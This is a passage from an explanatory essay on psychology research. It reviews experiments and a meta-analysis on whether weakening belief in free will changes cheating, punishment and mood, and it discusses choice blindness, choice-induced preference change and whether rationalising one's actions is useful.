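The setting may also have mattered. Vohs and Schooler tested students in a laboratory, while Zwaan and Nadelhoffer and colleagues recruited older people online, who may have read less carefully. Nadelhoffer and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check, but those who passed may still not have thought hard about each statement. The temptation to cheat was weaker too. A student in Vohs and Schooler's second experiment could pocket up to $15, whereas in Nadelhoffer and colleagues' largest study almost a thousand people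 were competing for ten prizes of $10. These differences might explain some of the failures to replicate. But if the effect depends on such details, there is less reason to worry about how people will behave after reading about neuroscience at home.

Another problem is that the texts change several beliefs at once. An extract in Discover Magazine's *Free Will Is In The Brain*, apparently from the text that Rigoni and colleagues used, likens belief in a soul to the old belief that the earth is flat. Nadelhoffer and colleagues found that the list of statements raised belief in scientific determinism by almost twice as much as it lowered belief in free will. People who behave worse after such a text may be reacting to the loss of the soul, to being compared to machines, or to the idea that their genes control them. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* gives a reason to take the first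 possibility seriously. It reports five large studies that followed up the helping findings of Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall, and the best predictor of helping was dualism, the belief that the mind or soul is separate from the body. These studies were correlational, so they don't show that attacking belief in the soul makes people less helpful. Texts that mix several messages could also produce inconsistent results if different readers take different messages from them, as Gooding's readers did.

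The best remaining defence of the original idea is that the manipulations were too weak to test it. In *Free to help?*, a 2017 experiment on altruism, participants who had undergone the manipulation rated their belief in free will at 68 out of 100, compared with 72 in the control group. In the fifth study by Nadelhoffer and colleagues, belief fell by only 0.15 of a standard deviation and cheating did not rise, which they regard as compelling evidence against a link between the two. If belief affects cheating as strongly as the correlations of about 0.5 in the original experiments suggest, a fall of that size should raise cheating by about 0.08 of a standard deviation. An experiment with 982 people would detect an effect that small only about one time in five.

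People differ much more in their belief in free will than these texts can make them differ. If doubting free will led people to cheat, those who already doubt it should tend to cheat more, but in *Many Labs 5* they did not. Crone and Levy's four studies in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?* (2018) also found no evidence that believers behave better.

These comparisons don't rule out harm from a sudden and complete loss of belief, because someone who has doubted free will for years may have found other reasons to behave well. Vohs and Schooler's own experiments came closest to producing such a loss, lowering stated belief by more than a standard deviation in each. Nadelhoffer and colleagues used much the same statements with far more people and barely changed stated belief.

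## What the experiments show when pooled, and how long the effect lasts

Besides cheating, researchers who try to weaken people's belief in free will have measured helping, prejudice, conformity, gratitude, punishment and other outcomes. Most of these experiments were too small to be convincing on their own. A meta-analysis combines such experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues published the first comprehensive one on this subject in 2022. They gathered 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, by searching databases and asking other researchers for unpublished results. Their search ended in the summer of 2019.

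### How far the texts move belief

To compare experiments that used different questionnaires, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues converted each result into an effect size, g. This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. Across 119 experiments, anti-free-will manipulations lowered belief in free will by 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. This means that a randomly chosen person exposed to the case against free will would believe in it less than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 58% of the time. The manipulations also raised belief in determinism by 0.17.

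Published experiments reported an average fall of 0.51, and unpublished ones only 0.23. The unpublished experiments had slightly larger groups on average and more often used an established questionnaire, so they were not obviously worse. The published results alone would make the texts seem about twice as powerful as the unpublished results suggest.

The size of the fall also depends on what the comparison group read. It was 0.18 when that group read neutral material and 0.42 when it read material in favour of free will. The second figure is probably larger partly because the material in favour of free will strengthened its readers' belief.

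The manipulations changed other beliefs too. In experiments that used the Free Will Inventory, belief in a separate mind or soul fell by 0.29, at least as much as belief in free will. On another questionnaire, belief in fate rose slightly, by 0.13. Holton's explanation requires a rise like this, and Vohs and Schooler's samples were too small to detect it. The rise does not show that readers also lost confidence in their own efforts.

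### Why the estimate for behaviour fell to zero

The 23 pooled experiments on antisocial behaviour covered cheating, aggression, prejudice and helping, with helping scored in reverse. Antisocial behaviour rose by 0.33 (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.55) after a manipulation meant to weaken belief in free will. On its face, this supports the original claim about cheating.

But 0.33 is suspiciously large, because belief fell by only 0.29. If the texts worsened behaviour only by weakening belief, behaviour would have to move by more than one standard deviation for every standard deviation of belief. Effects that strong are very rare in psychology. The experiments on behaviour may have shifted belief more than the others did, the texts may have affected behaviour in some other way, or the estimate may be too high.

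The excess probably comes from small experiments, which exaggerate an effect when they reach significance and may go unpublished when they don't. Large experiments are much less prone to this. Plotting each experiment's result against its imprecision can therefore show whether smaller experiments show larger effects.

Smaller experiments showed much larger effects. On the line that Genschow, Cracco and colleagues fitted, an experiment with 20 people per group would show an effect about 0.65 standard deviations larger than one with 200 per group. To correct for this, they extended the line to an imaginary experiment so large that chance would play no part. They did this in two ways, and the corrected effect was zero both times.

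That zero is less precise than it looks. The researchers recorded an estimate as zero whenever the correction pushed it past zero, which would have implied that the texts improved behaviour. The two estimates of exactly zero had therefore probably gone past zero. Small experiments can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, for example if the experimenters make sure that participants read the text carefully and believe the cover story.

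Two simpler comparisons also count against the original claim. The effect on antisocial behaviour averaged 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones. The unpublished average was not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two averages could be due to chance. The effect was also no larger in experiments where the text demonstrably weakened belief in free will (0.30) than in the rest (0.37), although it should be larger if weaker belief makes people behave worse.

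Only three specific outcomes had enough experiments to pool separately. Positive figures in the table mean more of the behaviour after an anti-free-will manipulation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
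| Punishment of others | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

The effects on cheating, conformity and punishment were not significant even before correction, and with so few experiments the correction is unreliable. Cheating rose by 0.94 in the three experiments that measurably weakened belief and by only 0.02 in the other five. A defender of the original idea might cite this difference, but it mostly repeats the original finding, since three of the four results behind the 0.94 come from Vohs and Schooler's own paper. *Many Labs 5*, which appeared after the search had ended, found no such effect.

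### A test for outcomes too varied to average

Because outcomes as different as gratitude and brain signals can't be meaningfully averaged, Genschow, Cracco and colleagues analysed the whole range of outcomes with a p-curve, which uses the p-values of the significant results rather than the sizes of the effects. If there were no real effects, every significant result would be a fluke, and p-values between 0.04 and 0.05 would be as common as p-values below 0.01. Real effects produce a surplus of very low p-values. For example, if every experiment had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, more than half of the significant results would have a p-value below 0.01.

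The p-curve for 49 experiments was almost flat and, overall, inconclusive about whether there was an effect. It narrowly passed the test for containing at least one real effect, but failed once the researchers removed the experiment with the most significant result. It also failed the test for showing that the experiments had found nothing. When the researchers included only experiments that had measurably changed belief, both tests were inconclusive. One variant of the analysis, which used the second result from papers that reported several, gave firmer evidence of an effect.

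This matters for Maya because the p-curve was the only part of the meta-analysis to include learning from guilt and imagining how one might have acted differently, with two published experiments on each. A p-curve can't show which results are real, so the meta-analysis neither supports nor undermines the finding that people who doubt free will learn less from guilt.

*The impact of free will beliefs on implicit learning* later tested a different sort of learning, which is how well people pick up a hidden pattern in a sequence of movements without trying to. It is a registered report, meaning that the journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the results. The researchers expected weaker belief in free will to help, by making people rely more on automatic processes. The manipulation lowered belief but had no detectable effect on learning. However, learning a pattern of finger movements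 is very different from drawing a lesson from a quarrel, and Stillman and Baumeister's finding still needs a large replication of its own.

### How small an effect could still be there

If behaviour changed by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in belief, a fall in belief of 0.29 standard deviations would change behaviour by 0.29 × 0.2 = 0.058 standard deviations. Nobody has measured the 0.2 figure, but it would be a fairly large effect for a general opinion to have on behaviour. If 30% of people would normally cheat on a task, about 32% would cheat after reading the text. An experimenter would struggle to detect this difference, but it could add up if millions of people read the same article.

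We can work out how many participants it would take to detect. With n people in each of two groups, chance typically shifts the difference between their averages by about √(2/n) standard deviations, a quantity known as the standard error. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a researcher needs a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used the same reasoning with a multiple of 3.24, which gives a 90% chance. Rearranging for 80% gives:

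n = 2 × (2.8 / effect)²

Reliably detecting an effect of 0.058 would take about 4,700 people per group, or 9,400 in all. The experiments in the meta-analysis averaged fewer than 100 per group. An experiment of that size would detect the effect about 7% of the time, hardly more often than the 5% at which it would find a significant difference if there were no effect.

The answer depends on the assumptions. Genschow, Cracco and colleagues mention research in which programmes changed behaviour about half as much as they changed intentions. The first row of the table applies that ratio to belief in free will. This is a generous assumption, because an intention to do something is much closer to doing it than an opinion about human choice is.

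| Fall in belief | Change in behaviour per unit of belief | Effect on behaviour | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (average) | 0.5 | 0.145 | 750 |
| 0.29 (average) | 0.2 | 0.058 | 4,700 |
| 0.18 (compared with neutral material) | 0.2 | 0.036 | 12,100 |
| 0.79 (text and statements together) | 0.2 | 0.158 | 630 |

The null result therefore does not rule out a small effect. The pooled figures for cheating do not rule out even a large one, because their confidence interval extends to 0.91. The large replications are the best evidence against an effect as large as the one reported in 2008, but even they do not rule out an effect of about 0.058.

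### Whether belief stays changed

A lower questionnaire score a few minutes after reading a text is weak evidence of what participants will believe days later. In the meta-analysis, belief in free will fell by 0.38 when participants answered the questionnaire straight after the manipulation, but by only 0.21 when they did another task first. These figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways, but they suggest that the effect fades within a single session.

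Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) followed people for longer in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, also a registered report. In its three experiments, some participants read a short text claiming that free will does not exist and others read a comparison text. In the first experiment, the anti-free-will text lowered beliefs related to free will on the same day and the next. In the second, the difference was still there a week later.

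These results, in which a few minutes' reading seemed to change an opinion people had held since childhood, may reflect what psychologists call a demand effect. Participants who return to the same study and see a questionnaire about free will are likely to remember the text and guess what the researchers hope to find. Some will give the expected answer, out of politeness or because they think that is the task. In the third experiment, the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the session in which they had read the text, and the text no longer had any lasting effect.

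The simplest explanation is that the lasting change in the first two experiments was largely a demand effect. Alternatively, the link between the sessions may have reminded people of the arguments, which then persuaded them again. Either way, if Maya read such a text on Wednesday and nothing reminded her of it, we would have no reason to expect her to believe less in free will on Friday.

So the experiments on conduct are poor evidence about later behaviour, even where they found an effect, because nearly all of them measured behaviour within minutes of the text. A warning that articles against free will make their readers less honest is justified only if the change in belief outlasts the article, and the best test so far suggests that it doesn't. The result also casts some doubt on the immediate fall of 0.29, since people can guess what a researcher wants most easily just after reading the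 text. If part of that fall came from participants trying to please the researcher, the real change in belief is smaller, and experiments would need even more people to detect its effects.

A brief change could still have lasting results if it came at a bad moment. If an article led the drinker to take a third drink that evening, she would trust her resolution less even after forgetting the article. We also can't learn much from experiments on a single text about someone who hears the case against free will every week for a year and comes to accept it.

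### Making the manipulation stronger

The last row of the table shows that a stronger manipulation would make an effect on behaviour much easier to find. In the meta-analysis, a text combined with statements lowered belief in free will by 0.79 and a text alone lowered it by 0.18, but the combined version was always compared with material in favour of free will. Manipulations also worked better when participants had to summarise or rewrite the message immediately.

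St Quinton and colleagues (2026) compared such methods directly in four experiments with 3,182 people. According to Omnicuris, a medical education website, participants received a text, a set of statements or both, and they either just read the material, summarised it or wrote about their own experiences. The text and statements together weakened belief most, and writing about personal experiences strengthened the immediate effect. Participants who received both and wrote about their own lives also chose lighter sentences for imaginary crimes.

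In the third experiment, neither the type of material nor the type of task affected beliefs measured at the end of the session, so even a carefully strengthened manipulation may lose its advantage before the participant leaves. The change in punishment concerned only what people thought should happen to an imaginary offender, so we cannot infer from it whether they would have behaved differently themselves.

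### A very large effect on mood

Asking people to write about their own lives creates a further problem, because the writing itself can have effects. *Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (Diel et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 people read a text for or against free will and imagined that it was true. They then chose three of six statements that fitted the text and illustrated each with an experience from their own lives. After each description, they rated how they had felt after the experience, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good). The group that had read the text for free will averaged 5.20 and the other group 3.25, a difference of 1.77 standard deviations.

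Diel and colleagues found an effect almost thirteen times as large as the 0.138 they had planned for. It is also more than twice as large as the effect that the strongest manipulations in the meta-analysis had on belief itself.

The memories offer a more ordinary explanation. One statement in the pro-free-will version was about being able to override the genetic and environmental factors that sometimes influence behaviour, and its counterpart was about being unable to. A participant might recall the day she stopped smoking as an example of the first, and the night she started again as an example of the second. She would report having felt better after stopping even if her opinion about free will had not changed. The question was about how she felt after the event, which may have happened years before she read the text.

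The experiment also offers no evidence that anyone's belief changed. Diel and colleagues checked the manipulation by asking participants what the text implied about free will, not what they themselves believed. Someone who firmly believed in free will could therefore answer correctly that, according to the text, it is an illusion. Like the self-forgiveness experiment, this one had no neutral group.

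It would help to change the order, so that everyone first describes the same sort of event, such as a resolution they had broken, and only then is randomly assigned a text and asked how they feel. If readers of the anti-free-will text felt worse, the memories could not explain it. They might even feel better, because doubts about free will made people more forgiving of themselves in the experiment by Walton, Bode and Bastian.

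Diel and colleagues also analysed two diary studies, which avoid the problem with memories because people reported how they felt that day or at that moment. As Kara-Yakoubian describes, 429 people in Germany answered prompts on their phones for six days, and 952 people in five European countries rated their happiness after their national team's matches in the 2024 European football championship. In both studies, people who believed more strongly in free will felt better. In the German study, each extra point of belief on a seven-point scale went with 15% higher odds of feeling good. Since participants felt good about 79% of the time, this is a rise to roughly 81%. The effect is believable and far smaller than the one in the experiment, but it is a correlation. The analyses controlled for life satisfaction and, in Germany, self-control, but not for how much control people felt they had over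 their lives, which in Gooding's research explained the link between belief in free will and stress.

### Judging others and governing oneself

Someone who comes to doubt free will may judge a thief less harshly without becoming any more likely to steal. Effects on judging others are also easier to find than effects on behaviour, because they depend on fewer steps. If a reader rates how much blame an offender deserves just after reading that nobody truly chooses, she is more or less applying what she read. For the same text to make her cheat, her doubt has to last until she is tempted and then outweigh her honesty and her fear of being caught.

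One large experiment did find an effect on how people judge others. Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 published online experiments, including a 2017 study of whether doubts about free will change how people explain what others do. People usually attribute too much of others' behaviour to character and too little to circumstances, and the original study found that weakening belief in free will reduced this tendency. The replication, with 2,822 participants, found a significant effect of 0.138 standard deviations. This is good evidence that texts arguing against free will can affect more than people's answers to questionnaires about free will, if only slightly and briefly. The evidence on punishment is more mixed. The pooled effect was not significant, and in another experiment professional judges who read such a text changed their beliefs but not their judgements.

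Surveys have reached far more people. In their 44-country survey, Walton and colleagues described ten minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving off, and asked how much the person deserved punishment. Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave ratings 0.11 of a point higher on a seven-point scale. The importance of religion in a person's life made a bigger difference, at 0.18 of a point. *Exploring free will beliefs and attitudes towards punishment* (2026) reports a similar link among British, Norwegian and Swedish participants. The Scandinavians were less inclined to believe in free will and more lenient.

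*Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment* (Martin, Rigoni and Vohs, 2017) is the largest survey and comes closer to people's own conduct. It analysed answers from 65,111 people in 46 countries. People who believed more strongly in free will were less tolerant of unethical acts and more in favour of severe punishment for criminals. Each extra point of belief went with only 0.02 of a point more disapproval of unethical acts on a ten-point scale. This link was absent in countries with corrupt and unaccountable institutions, whereas the link with punishment appeared everywhere.

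Martin and colleagues had only two questions to measure belief in free will, one about whether people make their own fate and one about how much choice and control they have. These measure something closer to fatalism and perceived control than to belief in free will. The survey also recorded whether people thought certain acts could be justified, not whether they did them, and many people do things they disapprove of.

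Martin and colleagues' results are correlational, so they can't "confirm causal conclusions from experimental research", as the paper claims they do. Belief in free will might make people punitive, or people who want to see wrongdoers suffer might come to insist that wrongdoers choose freely. A third factor might also produce both. In Norway and Sweden, for example, a tradition of lenient sentencing could affect how people think about crime and choice.

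A large sample does not remove this problem. Suppose that some third factor, such as a strict upbringing, correlates at 0.3 with both belief in free will and punitiveness. Even if neither the belief nor punitiveness affects the other, the two will correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is about as strong as the link Walton and colleagues found within countries. With almost nine thousand people, a correlation of that size is highly statistically significant. Researchers can adjust for the factors they have measured, as Walton and colleagues did for age, gender, religion and politics, but not for those they haven't. Another possible third factor is a habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires. A real influence may also fail to produce a correlation if something else offsets it.

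Judging others and controlling oneself sometimes overlap. On Friday, Maya has to restrain herself only because she is annoyed that her friend is late again. If doubts about free will made her more inclined to blame his job or the traffic, she would have less anger to restrain and might keep her temper more easily than a firm believer in free will would. But the same doubts could also make her less willing to make the effort. Even if both influences were real, they could offset each other, and an experiment that recorded only whether she snapped might find no effect.

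## When an explanation given afterwards shapes the next choice

Suppose Maya keeps her temper on Friday and another friend asks her why. She says she didn't want to embarrass anyone. That may be true, or she may have kept quiet because she had slept well, and thought of the embarrassment only when asked. Even then, if she believes her answer, it could affect what she does the next time someone is late.

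### False explanations that people believe

Rationalisation is explaining an action afterwards by reasons that did not produce it. It differs from lying because the person believes the explanation. If Maya snapped on Tuesday because she was tired, she is rationalising when she sincerely blames her friend's rudeness, but lying when she blames a headache she knows she didn't have.

An accurate self-report is just as sincere, but it gives the reason that produced the action. People can't easily tell by introspection which of the two they are giving. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, cites a long line of research suggesting that even people who correctly report the cause of their behaviour have usually inferred it, much as an observer would.

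Neurologists use the word "confabulation" for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage sincerely give. In patients whose surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, one half can respond to a picture that the half controlling speech never saw, and the patient may still give a reason for the response. Psychologists often use the word for the false explanations of healthy people who rationalise, too.

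On Cushman's account, people often go further and adopt the beliefs and desires they have invented, which can change their later behaviour. If Maya comes to care more about embarrassing people, she may act differently next week. Merely misdescribing Friday would not have that effect.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In everyday life, nobody can compare Maya's explanation with the real cause of what she did. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to solve this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. A participant looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one she found more attractive. The experimenter then passed her a photograph, and she explained her choice. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter passed her the photograph she had rejected.

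Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including swaps they claimed to have noticed only when interviewed afterwards raised the total to no more than 26%. Swaps were no easier to notice when the two women looked quite different than when they looked more alike. When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted it.

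Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness, and it isn't limited to faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had people in a supermarket choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to try their choice again and explain it. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

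Some of the explanations in the photograph experiment were certainly false, because they mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had. Others must have been about the original choice, as when a participant praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Many were too general to fit one face better than the other. Independent raters found explanations of swapped choices just as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real ones.

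The experiment shows that sincerity and fluency are poor evidence that an explanation is true. Johansson and colleagues suggest that, on a radical reading, the results cast doubt on ordinary explanations as well. But a false explanation can sound like a true one without having the same origin, and the experiment can't establish how often people are wrong about choices that nobody has tampered with.

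### Whether people go on preferring what they were given

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the trick with 40 people and then showed them all the pairs again. People chose their original face again 93% of the time when the experimenter had given them that face, but only 57% of the time when the experimenter had swapped it for the other. When they saw each face on its own at the end of the experiment, they also gave higher attractiveness ratings to the faces they had first rejected.

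People returned to their original choice 44% of the time after swaps they had not noticed, compared with 83% after swaps they had noticed. This difference is harder to interpret because someone with a strong preference is probably more likely both to notice a swap and to choose the same face again. The comparison between 93% and 57% avoids this problem because it includes every swap, noticed or not, and the researchers assigned the swaps at random.

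A simpler explanation is that people came to like the rejected face because they had spent longer looking at it. In a second experiment, the researchers openly gave 20 people some of the faces they had rejected and let them look for ten seconds. These people returned to their original choices 78% of the time, compared with 62% after secret swaps in another group of 20. The difference was only just statistically significant, and the analysis treated each person's several choices as independent, so extra exposure may explain more of the effect than Johansson and colleagues suggest.

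Participants in these experiments both believed they had chosen the face and explained why. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated believing from explaining in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, which used political opinions instead of faces. They ran the same experiment twice, with 140 and then 232 people at a Swedish university. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policies, such as returning schools to state control. The tablet then secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm the answers the tablet now showed, and the other half also had to give their reasons. Both groups could correct any answer that looked wrong.

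People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The table combines both experiments and shows how far people had moved towards the false answer, in points on a 100-point scale.

| What the participant did with the altered answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, without being asked for reasons | 3.0 | 1.5 |
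| Corrected it, when asked for reasons | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Accepted it, without being asked for reasons | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and gave reasons | 30.3 | 20.2 |

A week later, participants were still on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion for 41% of the altered answers they had accepted in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

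Strandberg and colleagues conclude that explaining a false answer makes it more persuasive. The table seems to support this, but it compares only accepted answers, and people who had to give reasons accepted fewer. The answers they still accepted may have been the ones on which their opinions were easiest to change. If we count every altered answer, including the corrected ones, people who gave reasons moved only about 3 points further than the others, and the difference was not significant in either experiment. People who spent longer explaining an accepted answer did not move further. Having to explain an answer may help some people notice the mistake and persuade the rest, so that the two effects partly cancel out.

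The evidence that a false belief about one's own answer has an effect is stronger, because the answers the tablet altered were chosen at random. Across all participants, altered answers moved about 12 points further than untouched ones within minutes. A week later, the difference was still about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

Some of this may have happened because participants were trying to be consistent. They came back to the same researchers and saw the same statements, so they may have remembered the false answer and wanted to stand by it. When Genschow, Protzko and Braem hid the connection between their sessions, the effect of a text against free will disappeared. It is unknown whether these political opinions would have lasted under the same conditions. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Taya and colleagues in which swapped faces changed people's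 preferences at first but not a week later.

The reverse mistake may have similar effects. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people reached the face they wanted through the wrong movement, they confidently rejected it, and that this changed their later preferences.

### Why the older evidence was weak

Psychologists had claimed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rated a set of objects, chose between two they had rated about equally, and then rated everything again. The rating of the chosen object went up and that of the rejected one went down.

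Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking for Greece as a holiday destination is 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 6, and her liking for Thailand is 3.5. Her ratings vary a little each time, and at first she happens to give both a 4. When she has to choose, she picks Greece because she likes it more. When she rates them again, she will on average give Greece 4.5 and Thailand 3.5. Greece seems to have gained half a point and Thailand to have lost the same amount, but her choice only reflected what she already liked.

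Johansson and colleagues describe how Chen and Risen then tested this by having some people rate the objects twice before choosing. The ratings moved apart in the same way, although the choice came too late to have caused it. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong except in a particular case. The older experiments are still in doubt, because preferences can appear to change when they have not.

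The same objection applies to a simpler experiment in which children and monkeys chose between A and B, then between the one they had rejected and a new option, C. If someone picks A over B because she already prefers it, her ranking of the three must be A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. She prefers C to B in two of those three rankings. So if all the rankings are equally common, two-thirds of participants will choose C over B even if rejecting B did not make them like it less.

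To avoid the criticism, researchers need to make sure the choice contains no information about what the person already liked. Choice blindness experiments do this if the analysis includes every swap, because the experimenter decides at random which option the participant will seem to have chosen. Researchers can also have people choose before they know what the options are.

### Choosing blind

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, had 96 four-year-olds take one of two toys, which differed only in colour, from a stocking without looking. Half chose which to take, and half took the one the experimenter had pushed to the top. All the children could then have either the toy still in the stocking or a third toy. Of those who had chosen, 67% picked the third toy, compared with 35% of the others. The children who had chosen seem to have turned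 against a toy they had rejected without seeing it. But part of the gap arose because the other children leaned towards the toy the experimenter had not given them.

The researchers also tested seven capuchin monkeys, using a sham choice much like the one Niv and colleagues recommend for children. The experimenter appeared to hide two sweets of different colours in a box of wood shavings, but left only one there for the monkey to find. When later offered the colour they had missed and a new colour, the monkeys took the new one 60% of the time, compared with 49% when the experimenter had openly hidden only one sweet. With so few monkeys, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

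In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told 21 adults that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. Only nonsense symbols appeared. The screen then showed two real destinations, with a star above the one the participant had supposedly chosen. Participants rated these "chosen" destinations more highly than before, and their ratings of the "rejected" ones did not change. In two further groups, where a computer openly made the choice, ratings of the chosen destinations did not rise.

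The effect was small. The rise for chosen destinations did not differ significantly from the change for rejected ones, and *Current decisions shape your future preferences* (Medical Xpress, 2010) quotes Sharot as saying the effect is "much smaller" than with ordinary choices. Johansson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of four studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's criticism, which found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

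The participants' existing tastes could not have determined which destination they "chose", so any change in liking must come from something that happened afterwards. Believing that they had chosen the destination could explain the change, but the cover story also gave them a reason to think that the choice revealed a hidden preference. Someone who believes the story and learns that she picked Greece has misleading evidence that she likes Greece, which a computer's choice would not give her. Her liking may therefore have changed because she drew a conclusion about her own taste, which leaves open whether the feeling of choosing had any effect.

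According to self-perception theory, preferences change because people infer what they like from what they do. The main rival, cognitive dissonance theory, holds that people change their preferences to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception, partly because people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one. This suggests that people who missed a swap felt no conflict, and so had no discomfort to relieve.

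Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2023), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for the effect in a large, preregistered online experiment with real money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. The researchers could therefore decide at random who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, with neither clearly better. They picked the target about equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it.

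Self-perception theory should predict this result, because taking the obviously better lottery reveals nothing about a person's tastes. But the result may also mean that the effect is limited to things that are hard to value, such as imaginary holidays. Either way, it counts against the idea that merely choosing something makes people like it more.

A small study by Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012), *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, suggests that changes in liking can last. People chose between destinations they had rated equally, and about three years later they still rated the chosen ones higher. Because these were ordinary choices, existing preferences could have contributed to the difference. The researchers therefore compared the results with those of a second group, who chose only after giving all their ratings, and concluded that existing preferences explained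 only part of the change. Only nine people from each group took part in the follow-up.

### Cushman's argument that inventing reasons is useful

If people adopt preferences because of choices they never made, rationalisation looks like a defect. Cushman thinks that it is a useful process which these experiments catch misfiring. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Instincts, habits and social norms influence what we do, and they contain useful information, because natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped them.
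2. Deliberate planning works with beliefs and desires, and it often lacks this information.
3. When we invent beliefs and desires that would have made an instinctive, habitual or customary action sensible, and then adopt them, some of the information becomes available for planning.
4. So rationalisation tends to improve later reasoning, even though it misdescribes why we acted.

One of Cushman's examples comes from Fiji, where custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic and especially risky for babies, but the women generally follow the custom without knowing this in any detail. Suppose that a mother notices that she avoids a certain fish, and wonders whether it is dangerous. At first she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. If it is dangerous, there is an 80% chance that custom would have taught her to avoid it, and if it is harmless,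 only a 5% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is dangerous is now:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If she then says "I avoid it because it's dangerous", she is wrong about why she avoided it, since she was only following custom. But the fish is dangerous, and she can now work out things the custom doesn't cover, for example that she shouldn't give it to a sick relative.

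Maya's explanation could also make her next choice worse. Suppose she snapped on Tuesday because she was tired, but explains it by deciding that her friend is late because he doesn't respect her. She was tired enough to snap whether or not he respected her, so her remark is no evidence that he doesn't. In the earlier example, she kept quiet on Friday because his feelings counted for 6 and the relief of snapping for only 5. If she now thinks he is insulting her, the relief may count for 7, and she will snap again even though she is paying as much attention to his feelings as she had resolved to.

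The two cases differ in how closely the cause of the action was connected with the facts. Custom had made the mother more likely to avoid dangerous fish than harmless ones, but tiredness did not make Maya more likely to snap at disrespectful friends than at respectful ones. Cushman's argument therefore requires both that habits and instincts are useful in general and that people are reasonably good at telling when an action reflects something worth learning. Choice blindness gives us little reason to be confident that they are. Even a useful custom can mislead, since the Fijian one also covers some harmless seafood.

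Cushman replies to this worry that rationalisation only has to be useful on average, and he thinks people's other beliefs limit the explanations they come up with. Someone who recoils from a snake will conclude that snakes bite, not that they shoot crossbows. That is plausible, but the experiments on choice can't show that rationalisation is useful. They support the claim that people adopt preferences to fit what they think they chose, but the choices were random or reversed, so there was nothing in them worth learning.

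### Entrenched mistakes, reputation and predictability

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, object that rationalisation may lead people to count the same information twice. In their example, a man walks his dog by the road instead of the river, partly from habit, and concludes that he must be afraid of the river. Suppose the habit pushes him away from the river with a strength of 2, and he invents a fear of strength 2 to account for it. The next day the habit and the fear push him together with a strength of 4, so he raises the fear to 4 to account for that. The day after, the total is 6. Eventually he is terrified of the river, although he has learned nothing new about it.

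This assumes that he can sense how strongly he is avoiding the river and keeps trying to explain all of it. If he notices only that he took the road, a modest fear explains his choice, and he has no reason to increase that fear. Still, even a single round gives the habit more influence than it had. If the habit was a bad one, he now has a reason to keep it, which may make it harder to give up.

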